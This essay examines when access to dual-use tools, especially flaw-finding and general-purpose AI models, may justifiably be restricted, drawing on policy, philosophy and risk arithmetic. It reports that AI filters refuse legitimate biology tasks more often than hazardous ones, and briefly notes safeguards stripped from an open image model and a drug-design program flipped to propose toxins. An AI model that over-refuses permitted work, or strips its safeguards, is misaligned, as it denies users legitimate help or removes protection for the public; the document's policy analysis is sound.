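# Restricting access to morally neutral dual-use tools, and the case for limiting general-purpose AI

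## What a dual-use tool is, and the ways access to one can be limited

A dual-use tool is a tool, material or piece of knowledge that can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. Examples include some chemicals, some viruses, and AI models that find flaws in software. A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do things its owner never intended. The program's maintainers look for these mistakes to repair them, while intruders look for them to break in. Both can give the same model the same request and get the same answer. Governments and companies therefore sometimes impose access restrictions, which are rules or mechanisms that limit who may obtain or use a tool, or which of its functions they may use.

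In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes first-hand how little skill it now takes to find one. Otto, a reporter at the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, spent six hours with two free AI models and found a flaw in WPIDE, an add-on that runs on more than 40,000 WordPress websites. Flaws of this type let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. Otto reported the flaw, and a third party confirmed it 24 hours later. Someone else could have used the same models to find the flaw and exploit it instead of reporting it.

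In November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws far more widely than before. He also said that AI lets developers find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*; the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a single month. Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers.

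### Two meanings of dual use

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces it to a 1993 text on technologies that had legitimate applications but could also contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Export law still uses it in roughly that sense. European Union rules define dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. The controlled list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment. *Definition of dual-use items*, a page on the Luxembourg government site Guichet.lu, gives the examples of a computer of a certain capacity and a naturally occurring virus strain such as Ebola.

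The other meaning of "dual-use" is having both beneficial and harmful uses, military or not. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a recent shift towards this meaning as attention moved to high-risk scenarios that affect civilians. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications* reproduces the US National Academies' definition for the life sciences, which covers research whose results could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, crops, the environment or national security.

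The two meanings often overlap, but not always. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a brain scanner for soldiers who may have been injured by a blast, a military application that few people would call harmful. Automated fraud is harmful but not military. The wider, beneficial-and-harmful meaning is more useful for questions about access, because a hospital that loses its records to criminals is harmed just as much as one that loses them to a military.

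Neither meaning is a moral judgement. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that people are wrong to treat the label as one, because it describes what others might do with a technology, and judging that requires knowing who is using it, for what and in what circumstances. Their view is close to the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses and users can be judged, but one can call a technology dual-use without accepting that thesis.

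### Narrow tools, general-purpose models and who holds the weights

How much beneficial use a restriction prevents depends heavily on how many other things the tool does. A narrow tool is built for one kind of task. MegaSyn, for example, is a program that proposes new molecules for drug discovery, and it normally penalises molecules that it expects to be toxic. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers reversed that setting in 2021, which only required swapping a 1 and a 0. They ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and obtained a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. These were only predictions, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make the substance and spread it.

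A general-purpose AI model can do a wide variety of tasks, most of them unrelated to any danger, such as drafting letters, debugging code and explaining tax forms. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models to estimate that 0.85 per cent of requests would be affected if users had to prove their identity or credentials to ask about pathogens. Restricting the whole model would also restrict its harmless uses, but restricting one dangerous subject can leave nearly all use unaffected, provided that somebody can separate that subject from the rest.

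The boundary of the narrow category is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts programs that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to tasks such as predicting where a drug will bind. That classification is reasonable for the report's purposes, but for decisions about access it matters more that such programs work within one field, so limits on them affect biologists and chemists but not the rest of the public. A protein-design program therefore counts as narrow when the question is who should have access.

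Control over access also depends on who holds the model. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numerical values that are set in training and determine its output. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and get back only the results. The company can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models open source, but most come without the training data and training code that the term implies, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

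Open weights let researchers examine a model from the inside, hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of languages that large firms neglect adapt it. But a developer that releases the weights permanently gives up control of the model, whereas one that keeps them closed can still release them later. Websites that host the files can take them down, which is a significant barrier to casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined users will find another copy. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The computing power and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest models are still an obstacle, and Tse and colleagues expect the danger from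 these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### From open sale to prohibition

Restrictions range from almost nothing to a complete ban. Under open sale, anyone can buy the tool, as with a kitchen knife. Under a register, sellers record who buys it, as American pharmacies do for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which criminals can turn into methamphetamine. A register does not physically stop anyone, but it discourages some buyers and gives investigators somewhere to start. Wybitul expects identity checks on AI users to work in much the same way, at a cost of under two dollars a person.

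Under a licensing system, people may not act until an authority gives permission, as with driving a car. EU export authorisation works this way. The exporter must tell the authorities who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose, and keep detailed records for five years. How restrictive a licence is depends on its terms. An individual authorisation covers one recipient outside the EU and lasts for up to two years, while general authorisations cover exports to whole countries, such as Canada and Japan, under set conditions.

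Vetted access, which AI companies often call trusted access, limits a tool to users whose identity, institution or purpose has passed a check, much as a hospital gives the key to its drug cabinet only to named staff. The case for it is that a request alone may not show what the user intends. In Wybitul's example, a vaccine researcher and someone trying to design a virus that escapes immunity might both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Their wording would be identical, and either could easily invent an explanation, but a certificate from a biosafety authority is much harder to fake.

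Anthropic runs a scheme of this kind for computer security, so what people can do with the same model may depend heavily on their level of access. The company had already acknowledged that its models' skill at finding unknown flaws was dual-use, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time of Claude Mythos, a model to which it limited access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the three levels of the company's Cyber Verification Program: one for defensive work, one that adds authorised break-in testing, and one with the fewest safeguards for a small number of verified organisations. In a test of 50 security tasks on the Claude Opus 5.5 model, the safeguards blocked every task for users outside the programme and 46 for those at the defensive level. They blocked none at the second level, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it does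 without safeguards.

Restricting use to government is stricter still. British police officers, for example, carry pepper spray, which members of the public may not own. The strictest limit is prohibition, as with chemical weapons under international treaty. A ban may have to cover more than the finished weapon to be worth having. Anderljung and Hazell note that the treaty also treats certain chemicals from the last stage of production as weapons.

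Real schemes mix these steps, and some apply the same limits to every user. Commercial drones have built-in boundaries that make them stop and hover, whoever is flying. AI developers can filter what a model produces, or leave material out of its training so that it does not become good at a harmful task. OpenAI did the latter when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its DALL-E 2 image generator.

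How a developer releases an AI model determines which of these steps remain possible. Registers, licences and vetting all need somebody who controls the supply. A company that runs a model on its own servers has that control, though imperfectly, as the NCSC's remark about illegal resellers suggests. Nobody controls the supply of a model once its weights are published, so publishing them resembles open sale with no prospect of stricter limits later.

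### Before, during and after a misuse

Restricting access to a tool is only one way to respond to possible misuse. Anderljung and Hazell describe three stages at which society can intervene. It can limit access to the means beforehand, reduce the harm during the misuse, or punish whoever was responsible afterwards. If someone might attack a hospital's computers, for example, society can limit access to AI models that can find software flaws. During an attack, the hospital can isolate infected machines and keep its wards running on backup systems. Afterwards, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and in the United States unauthorised access to a network can carry up to ten years in prison.

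Access restrictions belong to the first stage, together with limits on other things an attacker needs. A design for a toxin is useless to someone who cannot obtain the ingredients, so controls on chemicals can prevent some of the harm that people might otherwise rely on AI controls to prevent.

Most societies rely more on the later stages, and Anderljung and Hazell think this is for a good reason, because more is known closer to the harm. A supplier who is asked about the best ways to hack a network can't easily tell whether the question came from an attacker or a security consultant, while a detective can look at what the sender went on to do. Limiting means is less precise and nearly always prevents some legitimate use as well. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the harm prevented and the legitimate use lost the misuse-use tradeoff, and they offer a formula for estimating it.

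For some harms, such as nuclear attack, governments have little choice but to try to stop the weapons from spreading, because there is no dependable defence and threatening to retaliate brings dangers of its own. The stages can also support one another. If a company records what its model produces, and for whom, it may not stop a crime as it happens, but the records can help the police trace the offender and may deter others.

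### Misuse by people, and limits on the technology itself

All of this concerns whether to keep a tool from some people because they may misuse it. People who worry about AI often ask a different question, which is whether general-purpose AI needs limits because of what it is, regardless of who uses it. The two questions are easy to confuse because a rule against releasing a powerful model might address either concern.

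The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, from malfunctions and from effects on society as a whole. Checking users helps against malicious use. It offers much less protection against loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, because an honest, fully vetted user could be running the system. (In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.) Vetting also would not prevent unemployment if vetted firms replaced their staff with AI.

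Tse and colleagues draw a similar line for open-weight models. Their framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and society-wide risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than proprietary release does. If they are right, changing who holds a model does little about such risks, and any effective limit would have to apply to what developers build or how capable they make it. Someone can therefore consistently favour strict vetting for flaw-finding models and see no case for restraining AI in general, or hold the reverse position.

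Philosophers can establish whether it makes sense to call a tool neutral and still withhold it from some people, and they can supply tests for when withholding it is justified, but they cannot predict how many attacks a rule would prevent. Earlier restrictions provide better evidence on that question. For instance, researchers can compare deaths or crimes before and after a law on poisons or firearms. However, other things change over the same years, and nobody can copy a bottle of poison the way they can copy a file. Case histories of software and published knowledge are closer to AI in that respect, but they are few and hard to generalise from.

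Technical tests measure whether a filter or an identity check withstands people trying to get past it, but they cannot show whether those people would have gone elsewhere if blocked. Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task when they have the tool. Experiments on uplift isolate what an AI model adds by comparing people who have it with people who don't, on tasks that stop short of a real attack. The limits that companies placed on AI models in 2026 provide observations from actual use, but the period is short and there is no comparison case in which the companies released everything. Whether general-purpose AI needs limits of its own depends more on argument and forecasts than the question about misuse does, because the worst outcomes people fear from it have not occurred.

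## Philosophical arguments: can a tool be neutral and still unsafe to distribute widely?

The American National Rifle Association argues that there should be no gun control because guns don't kill people, people kill people. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, uses the slogan to illustrate the common belief that technologies are neutral and merely serve people's goals. The association's argument combines this belief, known as the value-neutrality thesis, with the claim that anyone should be free to have a neutral tool. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, as Miller (2021) notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, although it remains popular with the public and with engineers. But even if technologies are neutral, it does not follow that everyone should have access to them.

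### Pitt's case for neutrality

Pitt (2014) gives the most thorough defence of the thesis in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Pitt accepts that people use guns to kill and that engineers build things to further their own values, but denies that the values are ever in the things. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates a person or group to act. For example, someone who values honesty prefers to be honest, and this affects what they do. A gun has no values under this definition because it has no preferences.

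Pitt does not want to rely only on defining values as something that only humans can have, so he also argues that if an object contains a value, an observer should be able to find it there. A blueprint, however, shows only dimensions and materials. People also see different values in the same object. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, Pitt's university, may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player. It is unclear whose value the stadium would contain. One could reply that it contains all of them, because people's values influence every decision about what to build. Pitt agrees that values influence these decisions but thinks this makes the claim trivial, because values equally influence everything else people do.

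Pitt also worries about responsibility. If people believe that machines have values, they may blame the machines for what they themselves chose to do.

### Bridges, dikes, fishing boats and benches

The best-known counterexample comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980). The planner Robert Moses built unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, he wanted to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who needed buses to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but the example works even if Moses had no such plan. Pitt answers that the racism was Moses's own, because a drawing of the bridge gives measurements such as its height and the depth of the roadbed, and none of them is racist. If manufacturers had responded by selling lower buses, the same bridges would have kept nobody from the beach.

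Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, argue that some objects have a value built into their function. They compare a knife, whose function of cutting can serve many ends, with a sea dike. The dike's function is to protect land from flooding, which is very hard to separate from safety, the value engineers design it for. A defender of neutrality can answer that the dike only holds back water, and that the benefit of dry land is a fact about the people who live behind it. *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* argues that if an object's values depend on its function and its designers' intentions, other people will struggle to know what those values are, and the values can never change. The article proposes looking instead at which actions an object makes more likely.

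Dual-use tools, such as programs that find software flaws, are more like knives than dikes. Someone could therefore accept what Kroes and van de Poel write about dikes and still call such a program neutral.

The philosopher David Morrow makes a different argument, which John Danaher explains in a commentary for IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies. Morrow first refines the neutrality thesis to the claim that, roughly, a new technology can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if it is right to condemn someone merely for having it, as with a wish to hurt an innocent person. Morrow then looks for technologies that do harm even though their users are decent and know what they are doing.

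Morrow argues that such technologies exist because inventions change how much money, time or effort things take. Suppose that a woman three hours from New York would get 10 units of enjoyment from a Broadway show and 6 from a show at her local theatre, and that each hour of travel subtracts 1 unit. The six-hour round trip reduces the value of Broadway to 4, so she goes to the local theatre. If a new train cuts the round trip to two hours, Broadway is worth 8, so she goes there instead, even though her preferences haven't changed.

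Making an action easier can be harmful when many people respond to the change. Emptying a fishery is hard with rods and small nets but easy with industrial boats, and each crew gains by catching more even though all of them lose when the fish run out. A crew that holds back gives up income without saving the fish, because the others carry on. Morrow's other main example is television, which makes an evening's entertainment so easy to get that people neglect activities they would value more in the long run, such as learning an instrument.

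A defender can reply that overfishing is selfish, and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow answers that morality does not demand endless sacrifice, and that designers have no right to assume that everyone is a saint. Danaher agrees with Morrow that technology is not neutral but has two doubts about Morrow's definition of neutrality. First, the definition would let the drug thalidomide count as neutral, because its makers and users may have meant well and not known about its disastrous side effects. Danaher thinks this makes neutrality too easy to establish, and would let only blameworthy ignorance count toward it. Second, Danaher questions where to draw the line between decent and vicious preferences, since a fisherman who understands exactly how overfishing works and does it anyway seems to deserve some blame.

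Danaher also points out that technology can make good behaviour cheaper. Better monitoring, for instance, makes agreements between fishing crews easier to enforce. (Danaher adds that the thesis would lose much of its appeal if machines became agents with preferences of their own, a possibility that belongs with the case for limiting general-purpose AI.)

Miller takes up Pitt's challenge to find a value in the object itself. On Miller's principle, an artefact embodies a value if its physical features are necessary to perform a value-laden function effectively and have no other reasonable justification. An example is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which prevent homeless people from lying down. A defender could answer that the bars also help older people to stand up. If that reasonably justifies the bars, the bench does not meet Miller's condition. Dual-use tools do not meet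 it either, because their legitimate uses justify their features. However, Miller allows that objects can embody values in other ways.

Miller also rejects the charge that such values are trivial. A concrete structure is harder to undo than most human decisions. Attitudes to race in America have changed enormously since Moses's time, but if Winner's account is right, the bridges still keep buses off the parkways.

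In the same volume as Pitt's chapter, Verbeek argues that technologies help to form people's moral choices. On this view, a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Two critics object that we would then have to imprison the pistol along with the murderer. Verbeek replies that people can recognise a tool's influence without blaming the tool. Miller's reservation is that guns affect people differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. The difference between these two people may matter more for decisions about access than whether guns in general are neutral.

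### The missing premise

Even if Pitt is right that no tool has values, it does not follow that society may not restrict access to a tool. The argument from neutrality to open access also needs the premise that society may restrict only things that are bad in themselves. That premise does not follow from the value-neutrality thesis, and Pitt does not offer it. He expressly sets aside the question of whether Americans have a right to own weapons.

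The middle step is also implausible. Plato gave the example of a man who borrows a weapon from a friend and should not return it if the friend has since gone mad, even though the weapon is unchanged and the friend owns it. Cars are as neutral as knives, but few people think a ten-year-old should be free to drive one. Antibiotics are a harder case for this step because they can cause harm without anyone misusing them. Each patient may have an understandable reason for taking them, but if everyone takes them for every cough, bacteria become resistant and the drugs stop working. John Stuart Mill also discussed precautions on the sale of poisons without supposing that poisons were evil.

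Punishing people who misuse neutral tools and leaving everyone else alone is a good policy for most tools, and a defender of open access might fall back on it as a weaker premise. But the policy relies on people fearing punishment, and it does nothing for the victims of those who don't. Blaming the user also doesn't clear everyone else, since a murderer can be fully responsible for a murder and the shop that sold the gun can still have been reckless. In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi responds to the slogan that people kill people by asking which people: the designers, the distributors, those who profit, the users, or those who allow the tool to be available.

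Arguing from embodied values to a restriction is equally hard. If Miller is right about the bench, a city has a reason not to install it, but it doesn't follow that benches should require a licence. Morrow rejects neutrality but does not think this settles whether society should control research, because the effects of inventions are hard to predict and penalties could discourage useful work. Miller grants that people who accept neutrality can refuse to build something because they expect others to misuse it. Miller considers this a weaker reason than the object's being evil, because it requires them to weigh the bad uses against the good ones, but a decision about access to a dual-use tool requires that weighing anyway.

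The word "safe" can confuse a judgement about an object with a judgement about handing it over. Whether a knife is good or bad in itself depends on the knife. Whether a shopkeeper should sell it depends on what the shopkeeper knows about the customer, and he should refuse a man who has just threatened his neighbour. A law requiring a licence for kitchen knives would cover millions of sales by people who know almost nothing about their customers, so its merits depend on how many buyers are dangerous, how many of those it would stop and how much trouble it would cause the rest.

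Judgements about a single transfer can differ from judgements about a general policy. It is wrong to hand a knife to someone in a murderous rage, but that does not make knife licences a good idea. Each sale of a tool may be reasonable given what the seller knows, because each buyer is almost certainly harmless, even though a policy of selling to anyone who asks is almost certain to end in disaster.

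### One holder in a million

Suppose that each holder of a tool independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, and that nobody can tell in advance who will. The chance that a million holders are all harmless is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one misuses the tool is about 63%. With a thousand holders, the chance of at least one misuse is about 0.1%.

| Holders | Average number of misusers | Chance of at least one misuse |
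|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

If each of N holders has a probability p of misusing the tool, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the risk depends on the product pN. Making the average holder ten times less likely to misuse the tool therefore reduces the risk about as much as having a tenth as many holders. A good vetting scheme reduces both the number of holders and their average probability of misuse.

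Whether a 63% chance is alarming depends on how much harm a misuse would do. If each misuse of a kitchen knife kills one person, a million knives lead to one death on average. That death is terrible, but a million households need to cut up their food, and the killer could probably have found another weapon. If a single misuse of some other tool would kill 10,000 people, giving it to a million people would lead to 10,000 deaths on average.

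The average harm per holder is the same in a large group as in a small one. For the knife it is a millionth of a death, and for the more dangerous tool it is a hundredth. A laboratory that uses the more dangerous tool to develop vaccines might well do enough good to justify that risk, but someone merely curious would not. The main reason to limit the number of holders is that, if the people with the most valuable uses get the tool first, each further holder adds a similar risk for less benefit. But if one misuse would be so destructive that a second could hardly make things worse, the chance of at least one misuse matters more than the average number of misuses.

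The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the results are sensitive to it. If it is an annual rate, a thousand holders have about a 1% chance of at least one misuse over ten years. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of a successful misuse among a million holders falls from 63% to about 1%. Misusers may imitate one another, so the number of attacks could rise sharply after the first. A tool that is easy to copy may also spread beyond its first thousand holders.

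The other 999,999 people are still not guilty of anything. A restriction burdens them because of what a stranger might do, and they have a fair complaint if the burden is large or the danger slight. The arithmetic is a reason to restrict some neutral tools, though not always a decisive one.

### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) takes the argument from numbers to its extreme. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

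Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The government might have banned nuclear physics, but students barred from the subject would have started guessing why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Banning the materials would have been nearly hopeless, since glass and metal are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

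Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If hundreds of them each destroyed one city, that would be enough to destroy civilisation, even if none of them could do it alone.

The danger depends on both how destructive the weapon is and how easy it is to make. If a nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would be destroyed within a few years if the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release.

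Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. To avoid it, the world would need much stronger policing to prevent attacks, much stronger global governance, or both. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

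Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. Hanson had yet to see a data series for guns, germs, computer hacking or the like that showed small groups becoming able to do more damage, though many people believe in such a trend. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in 2026 is relevant to hacking, but it covers only a few months and counts attacks rather than the damage each group can do. Hanson's objection is a good one against confident forecasts of catastrophe. It is weaker against the argument from numbers, which requires an estimate of the danger from a particular tool rather than a general trend.

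Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Rules designed for a very unlikely disaster may work badly the rest of the time. This warning applies especially to Bostrom's most drastic illustration, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officers can intervene before an attack. A bad government could do enormous harm with such a system. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and governance, and warns readers not to take this as a sign that they are minor, so the paper does not show that the system would be worth having. Hanson's warning matters much less for a modest rule about one dangerous tool, because such a rule affects fewer people and is easier to repeal.

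The thought experiment also gives little support to access restrictions, because they fail in it. Bostrom considers such restrictions a great way to reduce some threats but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. They are more promising when a technology is new and still requires rare skills or equipment. If only people in a certain kind of biology laboratory could use it, closer screening of applicants might reduce the danger for several years.

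A tool can also be unsafe with only a few holders. The argument from numbers relies on the assumption that only very unusual people would misuse the tool, but normal people may do so if the incentives are strong enough. For example, a country might launch a nuclear attack because it fears that its enemy is about to. If each of nine holders had a one-in-ten chance of misusing a weapon, the chance of at least one misuse would be 61%, almost the same as for the million holders above.

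Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, doubts that dangerous technologies can be held back forever. Because large groups always contain some outliers, Sandberg expects somebody to eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, even if the law forbids it. Sandberg therefore puts more weight on speeding up technologies that make the dangerous ones less harmful. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies first where possible, and thinks even a short delay can help. On this view, restricting a dangerous biological tool could be worthwhile even if the restriction lasted only until countries could detect outbreaks better.

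## Tests for deciding when a restriction is justified

If a neutral tool can be unsafe to give to everyone, someone has to decide which restrictions on it are worth having. John Stuart Mill worked through such a decision in the final chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), using the sale of poisons as his example.

### Mill on poisons

Mill held that society could justifiably interfere with someone's actions only if they damaged, or would probably damage, other people's interests, and that even then interference was not always justified. Poisons were a hard case because people want them for innocent and useful purposes as well as for murder. He thought limits on their sale infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He agreed that governments should prevent crimes as well as punish them, but thought the power to prevent was much easier to abuse. Almost every legitimate freedom makes some crime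 easier, so a government can nearly always find a reason to restrict one.

Mill would have banned poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. But some buyers have innocent purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He also rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. He accepted warning labels, since no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous.

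Mill's main proposal was a register of poison sales. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what he sold and how much, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. Mill borrowed the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who used the term "preappointed evidence" for records made in case of a later dispute, such as a contract signed in front of witnesses. These rules would delay an honest buyer by a few minutes but make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

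A register cannot stop a determined poisoner. That may be acceptable for a poison that kills one person at a time, but it is much less acceptable for a tool that could kill thousands. Mill weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each measure by judgement alone, which was enough to choose between a label and a certificate, but harder choices may need numerical estimates.

### The misuse-use tradeoff as a formula

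Anderljung and Hazell suggest estimating the misuse-use tradeoff by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

"Uses" here means legitimate uses, and "effect" means the fraction of the harm or benefit that the restriction removes. Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of targetedness puts the loss of legitimate use in the numerator, but the formula is the version that fits their argument, since they think better targeting strengthens the case for a restriction. Harms and benefits include effects on third parties. For example, academics who lose access to a model can no longer examine it for faults, which is a loss to everyone who relies on it.

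When the ratios are multiplied, most of the terms cancel, leaving the harm the restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. A score above 1 therefore favours the restriction.

Suppose people make a million legitimate uses of a tool each year, worth $100 each, and ten misuses, which cost $5 million each. The benefits total $100 million and the harms $50 million, so the value ratio is 0.5. A total ban stops all uses and misuses, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5, which fails the test.

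Now suppose that the supplier adds a gate, such as an identity check, that catches 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses. It removes 90% of the harm from the misuses it catches and 50% of the benefit from the legitimate uses it catches, perhaps because the delay halves their value. The targetedness ratio is (80 ÷ 2) × (90 ÷ 50), or 72, and the score is 36. The gate prevents $36 million of harm and costs legitimate users $1 million. The formula leaves out the expense of running the gate, but even at $2 for each of the million uses, the net gain would be $33 million.

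### When a restriction is likely to pass

Decision makers rarely have such figures, so Anderljung and Hazell also give three conditions that make limits on access more likely to be worthwhile: other measures are insufficient, the harm is large, and a targeted measure exists.

Other measures often limit harm well enough that restricting a tool is unnecessary. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security, so there is less need to keep tools away from possible card thieves. Such measures are less adequate against chemical weapons, because there are so many possible targets and the victims may be dead before anyone can respond.

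Harm can be large relative to the benefits or large in absolute terms. DeepNude, a program that removed women's clothes from photographs, did so little good that Anderljung and Hazell would rather it did not exist. A ban on such a program passes the test because the value ratio is far above 1. Drug discovery programs may do more good than harm overall, but their misuse could do such severe harm that designing a precise restriction is worth a large one-time effort.

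Some tools are easier to restrict precisely than others. The owner of a drug-discovery program could keep it on a server, block designs above a certain toxicity, and approve exceptions for researchers who work on antidotes. Image generators are harder. A filter for violent words will miss a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, and a filter for sexual words may block a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke. Text for phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, can look just like a marketing email. For phishing, Anderljung and Hazell put more hope in logging suspicious requests and investigating accounts that make many of them.

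Tests suggest that real filters are less accurate than the gate in the worked example, at least for biology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that block a request before the model has reasoned about it, and these seemed to respond to wording. Such a filter could block an antivenom researcher's request to design something that binds to a snake toxin, because it contains the word "toxin", but allow a request to manufacture a toxin identified only by a sequence in an attached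 file.

If the gate in the example caught 20% of misuses and 40% of legitimate uses, its score would be 0.45, and users would be better off without it. But the legitimate tasks contained many words such as "pathogen", and the hazardous ones were written without them, so the results don't measure error rates for ordinary requests. They do show that a filter can be strict without being targeted. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case against refusing whole topics in computer security, and proposes judging each request by how much it would help attackers and defenders.

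### Substitutes and marginal risk

So far the example assumes that misusers give up when the gate stops them. If 60% of them find a substitute that does the same damage, the gate prevents only $14.4 million of harm. Legitimate users still lose $1 million, so the score falls from 36 to 14.4. It would fall below 1 only if more than 97% of misusers found such a substitute.

Substitutes also affect how strict the gate should be. The table adds a stricter gate that catches 90% of misuses and 8% of legitimate uses, with the same effect on each use it catches.

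| Restriction | Benefit lost | Harm prevented, no substitutes | Score | Harm prevented, 60% substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | $100m | $50m | 0.5 | $20m | 0.2 |
| Gate | $1m | $36m | 36 | $14.4m | 14.4 |
| Stricter gate | $4m | $40.5m | 10.1 | $16.2m | 4.1 |

When no substitutes exist, the stricter gate is better despite its lower score, because it prevents another $4.5 million of harm for another $3 million of lost benefit. When substitutes exist, it prevents only another $1.8 million of harm for the same lost benefit, so the original gate is better. A restriction that scores above 1 is better than none, but choosing between restrictions requires comparing their net gains.

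The decision to restrict a tool should depend on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do by other means, rather than on all the harm people do with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) brought this idea to the debate about open-weight models. It pointed out that such a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that much of the same information is on the internet.

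Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a danger from open models. The assessor describes who would do what, establishes how much of it already happens, and identifies existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. That did not make the six wrong, but none was enough on its own to establish that open models had increased the risk.

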